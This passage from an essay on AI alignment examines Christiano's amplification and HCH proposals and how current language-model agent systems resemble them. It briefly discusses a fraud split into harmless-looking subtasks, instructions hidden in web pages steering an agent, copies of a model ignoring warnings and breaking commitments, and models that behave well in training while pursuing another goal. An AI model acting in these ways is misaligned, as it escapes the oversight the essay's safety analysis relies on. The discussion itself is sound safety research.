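Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long questioned Christiano's proposal, objects that people may lose their good judgment when they see only a small piece of a problem. For example, someone fluent in two languages can translate a paragraph well without being able to explain how. If they see only two words at a time, they can't use most of that skill, and further delegation doesn't restore it. The same could happen with ethical judgment. A person might refuse to help plan a fraud but answer each of the thirty bookkeeping questions it divides into.

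On translation, *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* reports Christiano's reply that at some point you have to rely on statistical regularities that you can't break down. This seems right, but it means that part of the work will rest on patterns nobody can inspect. On values, the FAQ argues that an assistant can get many details wrong as long as it avoids catastrophes, which are much easier for people to recognise. That helps less if each person sees too little of the plan to recognise a catastrophe.

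Ought suggested letting people turn the whole tree into data and ask others to examine it for problems that no single person could see. Someone could discover, for example, that the thirty bookkeeping questions add up to a fraud. But no one person can read the whole tree, so the examination has to be divided too. Ought acknowledged that this might fail for the same reason dividing the original task did.

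Deployed systems mostly avoid the problem by giving nodes more context. A language model translates the whole paragraph, and Devin's manager can read a child's full trace. This gives up a protection that small pieces were meant to provide. Ought points out that if reading some data in full would make a person malfunction, others can analyse it piece by piece. An agent that reads an entire web page has no such protection from instructions hidden in it, although its parent may be safer seeing only a short report.

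People also disagree about whether copies of one person would work well together. Some critics expect HCH to suffer from the problems of large organisations even if everyone means well. For example, one person deep in the tree might return a wrong but very persuasive answer. Each parent is more likely to pass on a persuasive answer than a dull one, so in a big enough tree, the answer that reaches the top may be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate. Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thinks the comparison with organisations needs more support. Economists usually trace the inefficiencies of organisations to people having different interests, and copies of one person share theirs. A tree can also do far more checking than any firm.

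CooperBench offers some evidence that shared interests aren't enough to make copies of a model cooperate. Two copies of the same model had no rival careers or budgets to protect, yet they ignored each other's warnings and did not keep their commitments. Pairs of people did far better under the same constraints, so the failures may reflect the limits of those models more than a problem with HCH.

### A practical form of amplification, or only the same shape?

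Christiano has made the best case that agent systems continue his project. In 2023 he called agents built from language models an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Each model does a task that people can understand, and the models communicate in text that people can read. Weaker models working together can also do what would otherwise take one stronger model. He considers this safer because a more complex model is more likely to learn to behave well in training while pursuing a different goal. He also said that his proposals from 2015 and 2016 had described agents in essentially this form.

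The Bun port fits part of this argument. Sumner could spot and correct his agents' bad habits because the plan, the code and the reviews were all readable. But nobody can read everything that 2,000 agents write, and a person who samples a few handoffs could easily miss a problem that only appears when the handoffs are combined.

Critics answered in 2023 that the resemblance wouldn't last. They expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, rewarding whatever worked, which would produce planning that people could no longer follow. Christiano thought such training would make at most a marginal difference to ability. The critics were closer to right about that, since reinforcement learning on checkable results has become one of the main ways companies improve their models. Christiano also predicted that agents trained this way would still divide tasks into pieces that at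 least look understandable to people. That prediction has held up so far. Kimi's orchestrator learned from rewards how to delegate, and it still gives its subagents recognisable roles.

Outcome training matters because rewarding an orchestrator for its results adds an optimization pressure of the kind Christiano planned to avoid. In his exchange with Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argued that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures in the system". He planned to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. He never argued that safe parts guarantee a safe system. If a wrong answer passes the test, training makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer, however sensible its subtasks look.

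Amplification can use reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to need it, with rewards learned from the judgments of a person who has help from copies of the model. The book summaries used people's feedback in this way. Amplification differs from current practice in taking its reward from a person's judgment, whereas current practice often uses a test suite or a known answer.

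Some alignment researchers doubt that a model could become arbitrarily capable by dividing questions and learning from the answers, because companies rely so heavily on training with checkable results. One reply is that no amount of thinking makes up for missing evidence, and running an experiment often takes less work than deducing the result. HCH would face the same limit. Another reply is that the two methods are similar, since in both a system takes a long time to reach an answer and training then teaches the model to reach it faster.

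The second reading is more accurate for deployed systems. These systems divide work the way HCH does, but their most impressive coding results come from tasks with a good external check, such as compiling Linux or passing SQLite's tests. Christiano and colleagues considered it trivial to obtain a training signal for such tasks. They designed amplification for tasks that have no such check, such as choosing between two transport systems.

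Companies could use subagents for amplification. Anthropic could ask people to grade long research reports with the help of subagents that check each claim against its source, then train the lead agent on those grades. The reward would then come from people who understand more of each report than they could alone.
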